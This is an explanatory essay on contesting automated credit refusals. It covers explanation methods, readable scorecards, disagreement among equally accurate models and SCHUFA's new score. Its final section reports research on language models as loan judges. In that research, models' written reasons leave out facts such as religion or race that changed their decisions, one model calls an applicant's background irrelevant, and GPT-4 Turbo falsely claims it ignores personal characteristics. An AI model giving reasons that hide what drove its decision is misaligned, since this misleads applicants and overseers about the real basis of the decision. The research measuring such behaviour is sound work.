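An explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model even if the model is bad. Nora may want to know whether the lender misjudged her. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that the usual explanation methods can't show whether it did.

Decisions are judged here by the lender's own standards. A refusal is wrong in one sense if the applicant would in fact have repaid. Usually nobody can establish that at the time, so a refusal also counts as wrong, by a more modest standard, if the applicant's true probability of repaying, given the facts about her, met the lender's cutoff. The model may have estimated that probability badly or used incorrect facts.

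Many researchers have hoped that explanations would expose errors of this kind by clashing with common sense. For example, Nora learns that the lender would have approved her if she had drawn 80% of her credit instead of 82%, and she objects that two applicants so alike should get the same answer. If she is right, the model is wrong about one of them, but the mistake might be approving the applicant at 80% rather than rejecting Nora.

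A slightly adapted counterexample from the paper shows how. A lender approves anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, but its model estimates double the true chance for everyone below that level. An applicant with a true chance of 20% gets an estimate of 40% and is refused. A very similar applicant with a true chance of 26% gets an estimate of 52% and a loan. The counterfactual explanation is accurate, the objection that similar people were treated differently is fair, and the model is badly wrong about both applicants. The refusal was still correct because the first applicant's true chance of repaying was below 50%.

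Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for two other methods. Suppose a LIME explanation shows that asking for a larger loan raises an applicant's chances, which seems absurd. If common sense is right and the LIME formula fits the model closely enough, the model's estimate must be wrong for some profile near the applicant's, but the error may be too small to change any decision. Anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which nearby decisions almost always stay the same, can be used to prove that some nearby decision is wrong, but not necessarily the applicant's own. Most models make errors somewhere near most applicants, so a lender would have little reason to reverse its decision. The researchers consider one version of the Shapley value weaker still, because it relies on the model's output for profiles far from the applicant's.

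They propose three kinds of evidence that should change a lender's decision. The simplest is proof of a mistake in the data. If Nora can prove that the lender used a wrong figure, and the model approves her with the right one, then a lender that trusts its model has to accept that it should have approved her. To do this, she would need to see the data and try corrected values in the model. She could also offer facts that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. The lender has a mathematical reason to listen, since an ideal model with more information makes no more mistakes on average than one with less. In practice the lender has no model for arbitrary new facts, so the two sides have to negotiate.

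The third kind of evidence is disagreement among equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, so a lender could have ended up with a different model of the same quality. Suppose 70 of 100 such models refuse Nora and 30 approve her. Whichever decision is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a model chosen at random from the 100 has at least a 30% chance of getting her case wrong.

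That would be useful for Nora to know, but it is weaker evidence than the researchers suggest. The 30% is an average over all the models the lender might have trained, including the ones that would have approved her. If refusal is the right answer, all 70 models that refuse her are correct, and her lender's model is one of them. The disagreement shows that the lender's method is unreliable for people like her, which is a good reason for somebody to look at the file, but it doesn't show that this refusal was a mistake.

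Freiesleben and colleagues consider only errors by the lender's own standards and deliberately leave ethical objections aside. Explanations can be much more powerful in supporting ethical objections. If Earnest's letters had listed the average default rate at the applicant's college, applicants would have had grounds to complain of discrimination even if that rate predicted repayment well.

On this argument, an applicant in Europe who receives the kind of counterfactual explanation that the Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case may still have almost nothing to contest the decision with, although the GDPR also gives her the right to contest it. Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably entitles her to see her data, try other inputs and learn how much comparable models disagree. Neither of the EU judgments they cite goes that far. They concede that this would cost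 lenders money and might reveal trade secrets, but say that a lender that can't support a challenge should perhaps not automate the decision.

### Does the lender owe a justification as well?

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, wants lenders to give a legal justification for a refusal as well as a technical explanation. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and what supports it. A judge may form a view of a case on a hunch, but the written judgment has to rest on facts and law. Technical explanations describe only how the model arrived at its output. In Górski's example, an applicant who is told that being 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection learns something about the model, but not whether a lender may count age in this way.

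Górski calls compliance through such explanations a "regulatory fiction", and reads the right to an explanation in the EU's Consumer Credit Directive as covering justification too. Other parts of the directive give this reading some support. Lenders must assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances, and only what is necessary and proportionate to the loan. A consumer can hardly tell from a list of percentages whether a lender has respected those limits. The wording of the explanation right gives the reading less support, since it refers to the logic of the automated processing, its risks and its effect on the decision, but does not mention legal grounds.

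The Earnest case is a good test of Górski's proposal. The lender's rule on citizenship and green cards needed no technical explanation. But a duty to justify the rule, unlike better explanation software, would have forced the lender to address the real dispute, which was whether the rule was lawful.

It works less well for a pattern that a model found by itself. Nora's lender could say that it uses only lawful data, that the model predicts defaults accurately overall, and that people with short histories and high credit use often default. These points would justify relying on the model in general, but they would not show that the lender treated Nora correctly, and nobody at the lender has a better argument about the combination in her file.

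Separating the justification from the calculation also creates a danger. A lender with a questionable model could write a respectable legal case for refusing someone, based on her income and debts, when the model had relied on something else. The American notice was meant partly to prevent this. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 1976 Senate report, according to which creditors will be discouraged from discriminating "only if" they know they must explain their decisions. That works only if the explanation gives the real reasons. Górski asks for both a justification and an account of the calculation, but describes justification as the superior standard. In lending, a justification would be of little use without a faithful account of the model. The claim that technical explanations leave consumers confused also rests on legal analysis and on user feedback from Górski's own work on such systems,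 which is weak evidence for a general conclusion about borrowers.

### What people do with an explanation

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from the Financial Conduct Authority, provides much more evidence on that point, from an experiment with 8,860 UK adults. Each participant saw five imaginary credit applications, with the applicant's details, the decision and an explanation, and had to accept or challenge each decision as if they were the applicant. The researchers warned participants that the algorithm could make errors and paid them for correct answers.

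Two of the decisions were correct, one approval and one refusal. The other three were wrongful refusals. In one, the algorithm used a record of a debt collection account that the applicant had never had. In another, it used only debt collection accounts, leaving out the applicant's income of £180,000 and use of only 11% of the available credit. In the third, it left out relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

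The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first group saw all the data available to the algorithm, where it came from and how it compared with past applicants' data, but not which features affected the decision. The second saw the features the algorithm used, how important each was and the direction of its effect. The third got a combination of the two, and the fourth got that combination plus the exact rule behind the decision. The table gives the share of correct judgements in the first group and each other group's difference from it in percentage points.

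| | All available data | Features used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Reliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant facts overlooked | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

People who learned more about the algorithm's logic were worse at noticing that the logic was bad, but better at identifying which feature mattered most. On that question, 67% of the first group answered correctly, and the other groups did 16 to 18 points better. The other groups were also 4 to 6 points more likely to feel confident about challenging a wrong decision, and 12 to 16 points more likely to find the information sufficient. A lender that tested its letters by asking customers whether they felt well informed would have picked the explanations that did the most harm in this experiment.

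Belton and colleagues suspect that people who saw the logic checked whether the algorithm had followed it and stopped asking whether it made sense. One result fits this idea. When the algorithm relied on one feature, adding the exact rule to the explanation lowered success by 12 points. But they did not design the experiment to test why people behaved as they did.

In the first group, 94% accepted the correct refusal, so its members were not simply challenging every decision. But every group received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explaining a decision is better than saying nothing. Its definition of an error is also open to question. The researchers built a small decision tree from real credit records and counted a refusal as wrong when it did not match their own prediction that the applicant would keep up payments. Participants could spot the two errors of logic only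 by deciding that someone with such a high income must be a good risk. Freiesleben and colleagues use nearly the same belief as an example of a common rule of thumb that can be false, because large debts may outweigh a high salary. Some participants who accepted those refusals may therefore have been sensibly cautious.

Real applicants also want to know how to get a loan, which the experiment did not cover. Blattner and colleagues studied this by asking the companies for changes, ideally no more than four, that could plausibly get each of their 3,000 refused applicants approved within a year. To keep the suggestions realistic, they told the companies which features a person could change in that time and by how much those features usually changed.

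The suggestions worked better for the simple models. For the complex ones, four changes were often too few, and applicants needed either a long list of changes or much larger ones than people normally manage. In a model with 652 features, each has a small effect, so improving a handful achieves little. The test may be too strict because it changed the features separately, whereas paying down a card improves several at once. However, an applicant might borrow elsewhere to pay down the card, so the test may also be too lenient. The researchers found that advice about broad groups of related features could offer a plausible route to approval. Such advice, for example "reduce your card debt", would probably tell applicants little they couldn't have guessed.

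### Approximate reasons and bad data

Defenders of computed reasons can reply that the reasons don't need to be exact to be useful. If a letter lists a debt collection account as the most important factor, an applicant who has never had one knows that something is wrong, even if the account was really the second most important. Wachter and colleagues defended counterfactual explanations partly on these grounds.

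The FCA experiment partly supports the reply. More than 90% of people in every group caught the false debt collection record, while far fewer noticed that the algorithm had overlooked relevant facts. But 92% of the group that wasn't told which features counted caught the false record, and naming the features added only 2 percentage points. Most of the benefit apparently came from letting people compare the lender's data with the truth, which a lender can do without explaining its model. The imaginary applications were short, though. Reasons might help more with a real credit file, by showing an applicant where to look for one bad entry among hundreds.

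This help depends on the letter naming the bad entry. The letter may not name it, as in Shanklin and colleagues' example of two facts that matter only in combination.

Finding a mistake also doesn't show that it changed the decision. In the two-tree model, removing a late payment that belonged to someone else would not get Nora the loan, but correcting her credit use from 82% to 80% would. Her letter listed both reasons, but she can't tell which correction would get her the loan until the lender runs the model again.

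## Readable models and what they cost in accuracy

With a scorecard, Nora would not need the lender to run the model again. If the late payment on her file belonged to someone else, she could add back the 35 points she had lost for it and see that her new total of 160 clears the cutoff of 150. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models that allow this kind of check, instead of trying to explain models that don't. Whether lenders should take that advice depends largely on how many more bad loans they would make, and how many more good customers they would turn away, with a readable model.

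### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, pointed out that an explanation that matched a model for every applicant would be a complete copy of it, so nobody would need the original. A shorter explanation must therefore be wrong for some applicants. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one applicant in ten, and the reader can't tell which.

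An explanation can also match a model's output while using different features from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores, with race as one of the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS might use only facts such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

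This objection is strongest against approximations such as LIME. Shapley values and counterfactuals are exact, but they can give different reasons for the same refusal.

Rudin also argues that complex models are more exposed to data errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries for each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of defendants have at least one error on their forms. Lenders get most of their data electronically, but mistakes in credit files also add up as a model uses more features. Rudin adds that staff find it hard to combine a complex score with facts from outside the database. An underwriter can see that Nora's scorecard has no line for a signed job contract and decide how much the contract should count. If the model has several hundred trees, the underwriter can't easily tell how much of that information it has already picked up from other features.

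None of this would persuade a lender if readable models were much less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict, at least for data with meaningful, named features, as most credit data has. Her evidence includes her own work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid. On a fixed set of records, the methods differed in performance by at most 1%. Her team improved performance more by reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and starting again.

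Rudin suggested two rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model existed. The weaker one would require a company introducing a black box to report how accurate readable methods were on the same task. She doubts that companies will choose readable models without such pressure, because it is hard to charge for each use of a model that customers could copy onto a sheet of paper.

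### How readable models work

Developers often make a scorecard by rounding the results of a regression, which according to Rudin tends to make it less accurate. A program can instead search for the best card directly. In a simple version, it minimises

(share of past borrowers misclassified) + λ × (number of lines on the card)

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a line only if the line reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is difficult because the points have to be whole numbers, but the result can look like a scorecard that a person wrote.

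Anyone can follow the arithmetic of the finished scorecard, but it doesn't show why the program chose those lines. A fact may be missing because it doesn't matter or because another line already carries the same information. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that scorecards mostly suit problems in which each fact has a clear influence on the outcome. They do badly when the meaning of one fact depends on another.

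An additive model replaces the points with a curve for each feature:

log odds = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ)

Here *b* is the starting value and each *f* is a curve the program fits to past loans. To score Nora, someone reads the height of each curve at her value and adds the heights to *b*. Suppose the curve for credit use is at 0.9 for 82% and at 0.2 for 40%. Paying her cards down to 40% would lower her log odds by 0.7 and her risk from 26% to 15%, still slightly above the cutoff. A curve can also bend where the risk doesn't rise steadily, but it won't show whether a small dip reflects real behaviour or a few lucky borrowers.

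Developers can add a table or surface to an additive model to capture the joint effect of two features. The two-tree model from earlier sections is a small example. Nora could read its seven numbers in a minute, but the lender would still have to decide how to divide the joint effect of credit use and file age between the two features before it could write her letter.

Other models remain complex but follow rules that people set. In the Wells Fargo demonstration, for example, more missed payments could never lower the estimated risk. Without this rule, a few borrowers who missed six payments and then repaid their loans could lead the program to treat six as safer than five. The program rejects any split that would give a lower risk to the group with more missed payments, and it limits later splits so that they can't reverse this order.

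In the two-tree model, a short file raises the risk of people who have drawn most of their credit and slightly lowers it for people who have drawn little. If the lender rules out the second effect, the program might give everyone who has drawn little credit an output of −0.25, instead of −0.3 for short files and −0.2 for older ones. Nora's short history would then add between 0 and 0.7 to her log odds, depending on the order in which one changes the features, compared with between −0.1 and 0.7 before. Nobody could tell her that the short file helped, but credit use would still have no single value, since it would add between 0.35 and 1.05. If people with short files and low credit use are in fact safer, the rule would also make the model less accurate for them. With 500 trees, she could learn from such a constraint whether a feature raises or lowers her risk, but not by how much.

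*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) points out that rule lists, trees and additive models all become harder to follow as they grow. Some developers compromise with a hybrid, which *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes as a readable model with a nonlinear component on top. The lender can then read most of the score, but if an applicant was refused because of the nonlinear component, the readable part doesn't contain the reason.

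### How much accuracy lenders give up

The best-known test in Rudin's favour is a 2018 contest run by FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit scores. FICO supplied loan data and asked researchers to build a black box model and explain it. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* (2019) recounts how Rudin's team ignored the instructions and submitted a model that needed no separate explanation. Their "two-layer additive risk model" scores groups of related features and then combines the scores.

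According to *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), the model classified 73.8% of applicants correctly and had an AUC of 0.806. No other model in the comparison did better. A simpler, single-layer version had an AUC of 0.805.

The contest data suited readable models unusually well. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the team's original description, says the data had only 23 features, each understandable by itself. The team expected most methods to perform about equally on data like that. Good and bad borrowers were also about equally common, unlike in ordinary lending. The AUC had a margin of 0.025 either way, so a small advantage for black boxes would have been hard to detect.

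Readable models lose more accuracy in broader comparisons. In a 2015 benchmark, Lessmann and colleagues tested 41 methods on several credit datasets. Methods that combine many models, such as boosted trees, gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC, a result that *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring* (2026) still uses as its baseline. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) also warns that readable methods may not predict well enough.

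A few points of AUC can matter a lot to a lender. Suppose that the scores of people who would repay and of people who would default follow bell curves of equal width, and that the lender approves 90% of those who would repay. If its model's AUC rises from 0.78 to 0.82, the share of defaulters it approves falls from 57.5% to 49.5%, or 80 fewer bad loans per 1,000 such applicants.

Readability does not account for all of the accuracy gap, however. In the FinRegLab evaluation, the boosted trees that beat a logistic regression also used nearly 15 times as many features, and a small neural network with the same features as the regression did worse than the regression. The extra features may therefore have mattered more than the complexity, although a model with 652 features could hardly stay readable.

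### The argument for regulating complex models

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) makes the opposing case using US credit bureau records. The researchers trained boosted trees with 518 features on the records of people who had opened a credit card in 2012, and compared the trees with a linear regression on five features. The lender in their test approves anyone with at least an 85% estimated chance of repaying.

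| Applicants approved in a good economy | Boosted trees | Five-feature model |
|---|---|---|
| Out of every 1,000 who would default | 534 | 632 |
| Out of every 1,000 who would repay | 897 | 882 |

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 1,000 of them would default. The boosted trees approve 98 fewer defaulters and about 130 more people who would repay. If a repaid loan earns $900 and a default costs $6,000, as at Nora's lender, the difference is worth about $705,000, or $70 per application.

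The advantage shrinks in a simulated recession, in which the trees approve 648 of every 1,000 defaulters and the simple model approves 678. But Blattner, Nelson and Spiess made the strong assumption that 50,000 people whom card issuers had recently turned down would all repay in good times and all default in bad times. This assumption also affects the figures in the table.

Their main concern is how a regulator should supervise a lender whose aims differ from its own. The regulator might want similar approval rates across ethnic groups, for example. It could allow only models simple enough to read in full, or it could allow complex models and check a short summary of each one. The summary is a linear formula fitted to predict the model's scores from five features the regulator picks. The regulator sets the formula's coefficients, and the lender can choose any model whose summary matches.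 In one case, the regulator reduced the coefficient on the share of accounts with a past delinquency from 0.256 to 0.143, so a 10-point increase in that share added 1.1 percentage points less to the predicted default rate.

A general summary uses the five features that best predict repayment, while a targeted one uses the five that best predict which group an applicant belongs to. The next table shows how much more often the lender would approve majority applicants than minority ones, in percentage points. Prediction error is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome.

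| Rule for the lender | Approval gap | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Five-feature model only | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Complex model, general summary | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex model, targeted summary | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

Requiring a simple model gave worse results on both measures than either way of supervising a complex one. It still narrowed the gap considerably. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess say in their introduction that it reduced the gap by only 1.0 percentage point, but their table shows a fall from 4.55 to 1.79.

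They also prove when supervision by summary is better for the regulator. If both policies use summaries or models of the same size, it depends on whether

error in summarising (lender's ideal model − regulator's ideal model) < error in summarising (regulator's ideal model)

The disagreement has to be easier to describe than a good credit model. A short check is enough if a few features account for most of the ethnic gap, but a simple model may be safer if the disagreement is spread thinly over hundreds.

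This is a good argument against forcing lenders to use very simple models. It is weaker against Rudin, because a regression on five features doesn't represent readable models well. Scorecards and additive models can use more features and capture curved relationships. Her stricter rule would also let a lender use boosted trees if no readable model performed as well. The summaries describe a model's average behaviour to a regulator that already knows what it is looking for, so Nora would learn nothing from them about her own refusal.

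The effect of complexity on fairness is also less settled than the table suggests. In this study, the unrestricted complex model had the widest approval gap, but Gilson (2022), in *Trust but Verify*, quotes Blattner as saying that the complex models in the FinRegLab work were more equal across demographic groups.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues treat disagreement among equally good models, known as predictive multiplicity, as a reason to reconsider a refusal. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) defines it as occurring when a model's error rate is within a small margin of the best model's but the two give at least one person different results. Researchers measure it by ambiguity and discrepancy. Ambiguity is the share of people whom at least one of the near-equal models treats differently from the best one. Discrepancy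 is the largest share whose results would change if the lender switched from the best model to a single near-equal one.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how often two models disagree. If two models are each wrong about 20 of 100 applicants, they agree about everyone when they are wrong about the same 20, and disagree about 40 when they are wrong about none of the same people. In the FICO test, the two readable models were right about 73.8% and 73.6% of applicants, so they could have disagreed about as few as 0.2% of applicants or as many as 52.6%.

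Much of the measurement has been in criminal justice. In one dataset on violent reoffending, *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) found that models within 1% of the best gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people. These are worst-case figures because they count a person even if only one model's prediction differs. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that the problem may be far less severe than such figures suggest, because it depends on how much the models' predictions overlap, not on how many models exist.

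When the German credit bureau SCHUFA changed its scoring method, about 8% of people moved into a worse class and about 9% into a better one, although the data it held on them had not changed, according to *Neuer SCHUFA-Score stuft viele Verbraucher deutlich schlechter ein*. The two methods therefore disagreed about roughly 17% of people. This is only a rough guide to predictive multiplicity, because one method may be more accurate than the other and some people may have moved only because of where SCHUFA drew the new class boundaries. A worse class also doesn't always lead to a refusal.

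Multiplicity helps Rudin's case because when many models predict about equally well, one of them is more likely to be readable. If one is, a lender can choose it without losing accuracy, and would find it hard to defend choosing an unreadable one.

But a refusal based on a readable model can be just as arbitrary. In an example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, 102 competing models were still within 1% of the best after the researchers also ranked them on another criterion. A lender could likewise find many good scorecards, and an applicant refused under one might be approved under another. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which studied medical data, concludes that relying on any single model exposes some people to outcomes that depend on a random starting number. An applicant may understand every line of the scorecard used to refuse her and still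 have been refused because the lender chose arbitrarily between scorecards.

Disagreement between competing models matters most for applicants close to the cutoff. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) proposes measuring the range of risk estimates that such models give the same person. With a 13% cutoff, all the models would refuse Nora if her estimates ranged from 22% to 30%. If another applicant's estimates ranged from 9% to 17%, the decision would depend on which model the lender chose, and the lender could withhold the automatic decision and examine the file.

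### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA replaced a score based on about 250 data attributes with one based on 12, according to a law firm's client alert on Mondaq. SCHUFA holds data on more than 68 million people. The European rulings on credit scores had made it harder for SCHUFA to keep its method secret, and the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia said after the rulings that more transparency was unavoidable, as *Schufa stellt Bonitätssystem um* reports.

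The new score is a scorecard of the kind Rudin recommends. mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* lists the most points available for each criterion.

| Criterion | Most points | How to get them |
|---|---|---|
| Payment problems | 264 | None on record |
| Enquiries and new contracts for bank accounts and credit cards, past year | 117 | No enquiries |
| Enquiries from outside banking, past year | 99 | One at most |
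| Time at current address | 94 | 20 years |
| Age of oldest credit card | 81 | 15 years |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 69 | 20 years |
| New instalment loans, past year | 66 | None |
| Longest remaining term of instalment loans | 61 | No loan, or a short one |
| Mortgage | 55 | Have one |
| Identity check | 38 | Complete one |
| Age of newest credit line | 36 | Two years, or no credit line |
| Status of instalment loans | 19 | Repaid a loan as agreed |

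The points add up to 999. A score of 776 or more is "excellent", 709 to 775 "good" and 642 to 708 "acceptable". People with unsettled payment problems get no score. Someone who has just settled a default gets 100 points on the first line, and this rises to 152 after two years.

Because people can read the card, they can question it. Someone who settled a default yesterday but has full points on every other line scores 835, which is still excellent. Up to 244 points depend on how long a person has had the same address, credit card and bank contract, almost as many as depend on paying bills. The card does not include income or savings.

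vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, collected complaints from advice centres between March and May 2026. In vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts objects to his score of 695. A 22-year-old complains that the score treats ordinary features of being young as risks. SCHUFA says that age is not a criterion, according to the consumer finance publisher Biallo, but few 22-year-olds can have had a credit card for 15 years. vzbv warns that these cases were chosen because they were striking and don't show how common such problems are.

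Some people also complained that they could not find out why their score had worsened, even though SCHUFA had published the new criteria. They can add up the new points, but they have no breakdown of the old score, so they can't work out which facts caused the change. Others said that SCHUFA answered their questions with general information or not at all.

A published score can also change how people behave without making them better borrowers. vzbv's *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* (2025) gives the example of someone who avoids moving house to protect their score, which doesn't make them more likely to pay bills on time. Rudin responds to worries about gaming by arguing that a well-designed score should improve only when creditworthiness improves. By that standard, a criterion that penalizes moving looks poorly designed, even if people who move often do default more.

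SCHUFA's switch could have shown how much accuracy a readable score loses on a national scale, but the bureau's explanation of the score gives no accuracy figures. SCHUFA says it updated the score because consumer behaviour had changed since 2016 and people wanted more transparency. Without a comparison of default rates under the old and new scores, outsiders can't tell whether reducing 250 attributes to 12 made lending decisions worse. Rudin's weaker rule would have required such a comparison if SCHUFA had been introducing a black box, but it would not apply to a company switching to a readable model.

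An applicant who can recalculate the score may still be unable to recalculate the lender's decision. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* put adoption at around 25% of the companies that had used its older industry scores, with about 50% expected by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get approval before they switch. Until a bank switches, a customer may check a readable score on her phone while the bank uses an older one.

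In September 2026 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the broadcaster NDR revealed that SCHUFA had also been offering banks a separate mortgage score since summer 2025, which consumers could not see in the app. Hampel and Heck, in *Was die Schufa lieber nicht erzählt*, recall that the press release for the new score had opened with the words "ein Score" (one score). SCHUFA replied that it had never promised only one score and would publish the mortgage criteria once that score became relevant to consumers. *Bericht: Schufa nutzt weitere Scores* reports about 300 mortgage scores a week, compared with 300,000 of the new ones.

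IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) criticises the secrecy but defends the separate score, because a bank should not assess a €500,000 mortgage like a €5,000 consumer loan. It also reports that business customers can buy summary data from a pool of up to 40 characteristics, such as how many loans a person has. This suggests that some lenders want more information than the 12 criteria provide. SCHUFA says it doesn't know how its customers use the extra data, so it can't explain that part of their decisions to rejected applicants.

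## Language models that judge loan applications and explain themselves

A SCHUFA score is the sum of the points for twelve criteria, so people can check how it was produced. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also provides readable reasons. But it can write fluent reasons for almost any decision, and they may not describe how it reached that decision.

### How a language model would assess Nora

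Developers train a language model on a huge collection of web pages, books and other documents to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). To assess Nora, a lender would write a prompt that lists her income, credit use and late payment and asks for a decision. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. The lender doesn't have to fit the model to its own past loans, so the model will have learned about credit risk largely from what people have written about it.

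AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, gave three small language models loan records from Lending Club and asked for the probability that the borrower would repay in full, followed by a brief explanation. Because a model produces its tokens one after another, the explanation could not affect the probability. Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the decision because it becomes part of the input for everything that follows, but the decision can still depend on facts that don't appear in it.

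The three language models had AUCs between 0.61 and 0.67, compared with 0.73 for boosted trees, even though the data included a risk grade for each loan. These language models are far weaker than the best models of 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would predict defaults.

### What lenders use language models for

Lenders seem to use language models mostly for paperwork. In Thomson Reuters' *Banks are using AI to review loans* (2026), an accounting adviser discussing estimates of loan losses, not approvals, says that banks mainly use AI to refresh borrowers' credit scores, update the value of collateral and match terms across loan documents. An earlier survey, McKinsey's *Embracing generative AI in credit risk*, found that 20% of the organisations surveyed had put at least one use into practice. The possible uses it describes include summarising meetings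 and drafting messages to customers. Zest AI, which sells lending software, reports that 67% of 106 US lenders had carried out a generative AI strategy or would do so by 2026, but this might mean only a chatbot.

None of these surveys shows lenders leaving approvals to a language model. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, tested such models on mortgage applications but don't expect lenders to use general-purpose ones directly to judge them. A language model that only reads the paperwork can still determine the outcome, though. If it misreads Nora's payslip, the lender will refuse her for a low income she doesn't have, even if its scorecard is easy to read.

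Researchers have also proposed using language models to write the reasons for a decision that another model made. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) distinguishes two roles. A translator puts the Shapley values into sentences, while an autonomous explainer must itself work out which features mattered. A lender can check a translator by comparing its text with the values. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes developers who give the language model only the few largest values and forbid it to invent numbers. It also warns that a fluent but unfounded account can be more persuasive than the correct one.

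Even a true explanation may not help the applicant. Suppose she fails five of a lender's policy rules, each of which is enough for a refusal. If the refusal letter is limited to four reasons, it leaves out the fifth, and the lender will refuse her again after she fixes only the four problems listed. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) describes this failure in explanations that language models write for decisions made by a separate set of rules.

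### Changing one fact and reading the reasons

When a language model makes the decision itself, researchers usually test its reasons by giving it two applications that differ in one fact. If the decisions differ, the researchers check whether the model's written reasons cite that fact.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this test and ran it on seven models from 2025 or earlier, using up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications. One language model read a small sample of the applications and suggested facts that might affect the decision. The researchers then used language models to write two versions of each application, for example one from a man and one from a woman, and told the model under test to act as a loan officer.

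Suppose the model approves 220 applicants only in the first version and 130 only in the second. McNemar's test, which the researchers used to rule out chance, compares these two numbers:

(220 − 130)² / (220 + 130) = 23.1

If the fact made no difference, a result this large would occur less than once in 100,000 tries. The approval rate differs by 3.6 percentage points (90 of 2,500 applicants), but 350 applicants got different decisions on the two versions. Some of those changes may be due to chance, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

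The researchers counted a fact as unmentioned if it appeared in a model's reasons in 30% or fewer of the cases where the decision changed. All seven models had at least one such fact in the loan test.

| Fact that raised the approval rate | Models affected | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant is a woman | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Proficient English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
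| Applicant belongs to an ethnic minority | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Applicant belongs to a minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |

One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one version, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. It approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither answer gave religion as a reason. Across all the pairs in which changing the religion changed this model's decision, the model cited religion in its reasons 12.4% of the time.

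Every figure in the first answer was correct, but a refusal letter based on it would be misleading and would hide a factor that the lender cannot legally use.

A model can pass the test by dismissing a fact as irrelevant, since this counts as mentioning it, even if the fact changed the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote that an applicant's background was "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", and the procedure sometimes removed facts from its list of unmentioned influences because of this. If the background did affect the decision, such a statement is more misleading than not mentioning the background.

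The individual figures are also uncertain. The rewritten applications may differ in more than the intended fact, although the researchers discarded 42% of the proposed facts after a quality check. Across their loan, hiring and university admissions tests, a third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. However, when the researchers instructed a model to secretly favour certain applicants, the procedure detected 85% of these biases.

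### A mortgage experiment with the opposite result

Bowen and colleagues started from 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022. They made six versions of each, combining two races with three credit scores, and asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. It recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. At a credit score about 60 points below average, the estimated gap was 13.3 percentage points. It also recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. The researchers found similar patterns across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and also when only a name or a city suggested the applicant's race.

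The experiment's prompt allowed no written reasons, so the results can't show whether the model would have mentioned race. The researchers separately asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate in evaluating loan applications. It answered that it relied on objective criteria and did not take personal characteristics into account, which was false for the decisions in this experiment.

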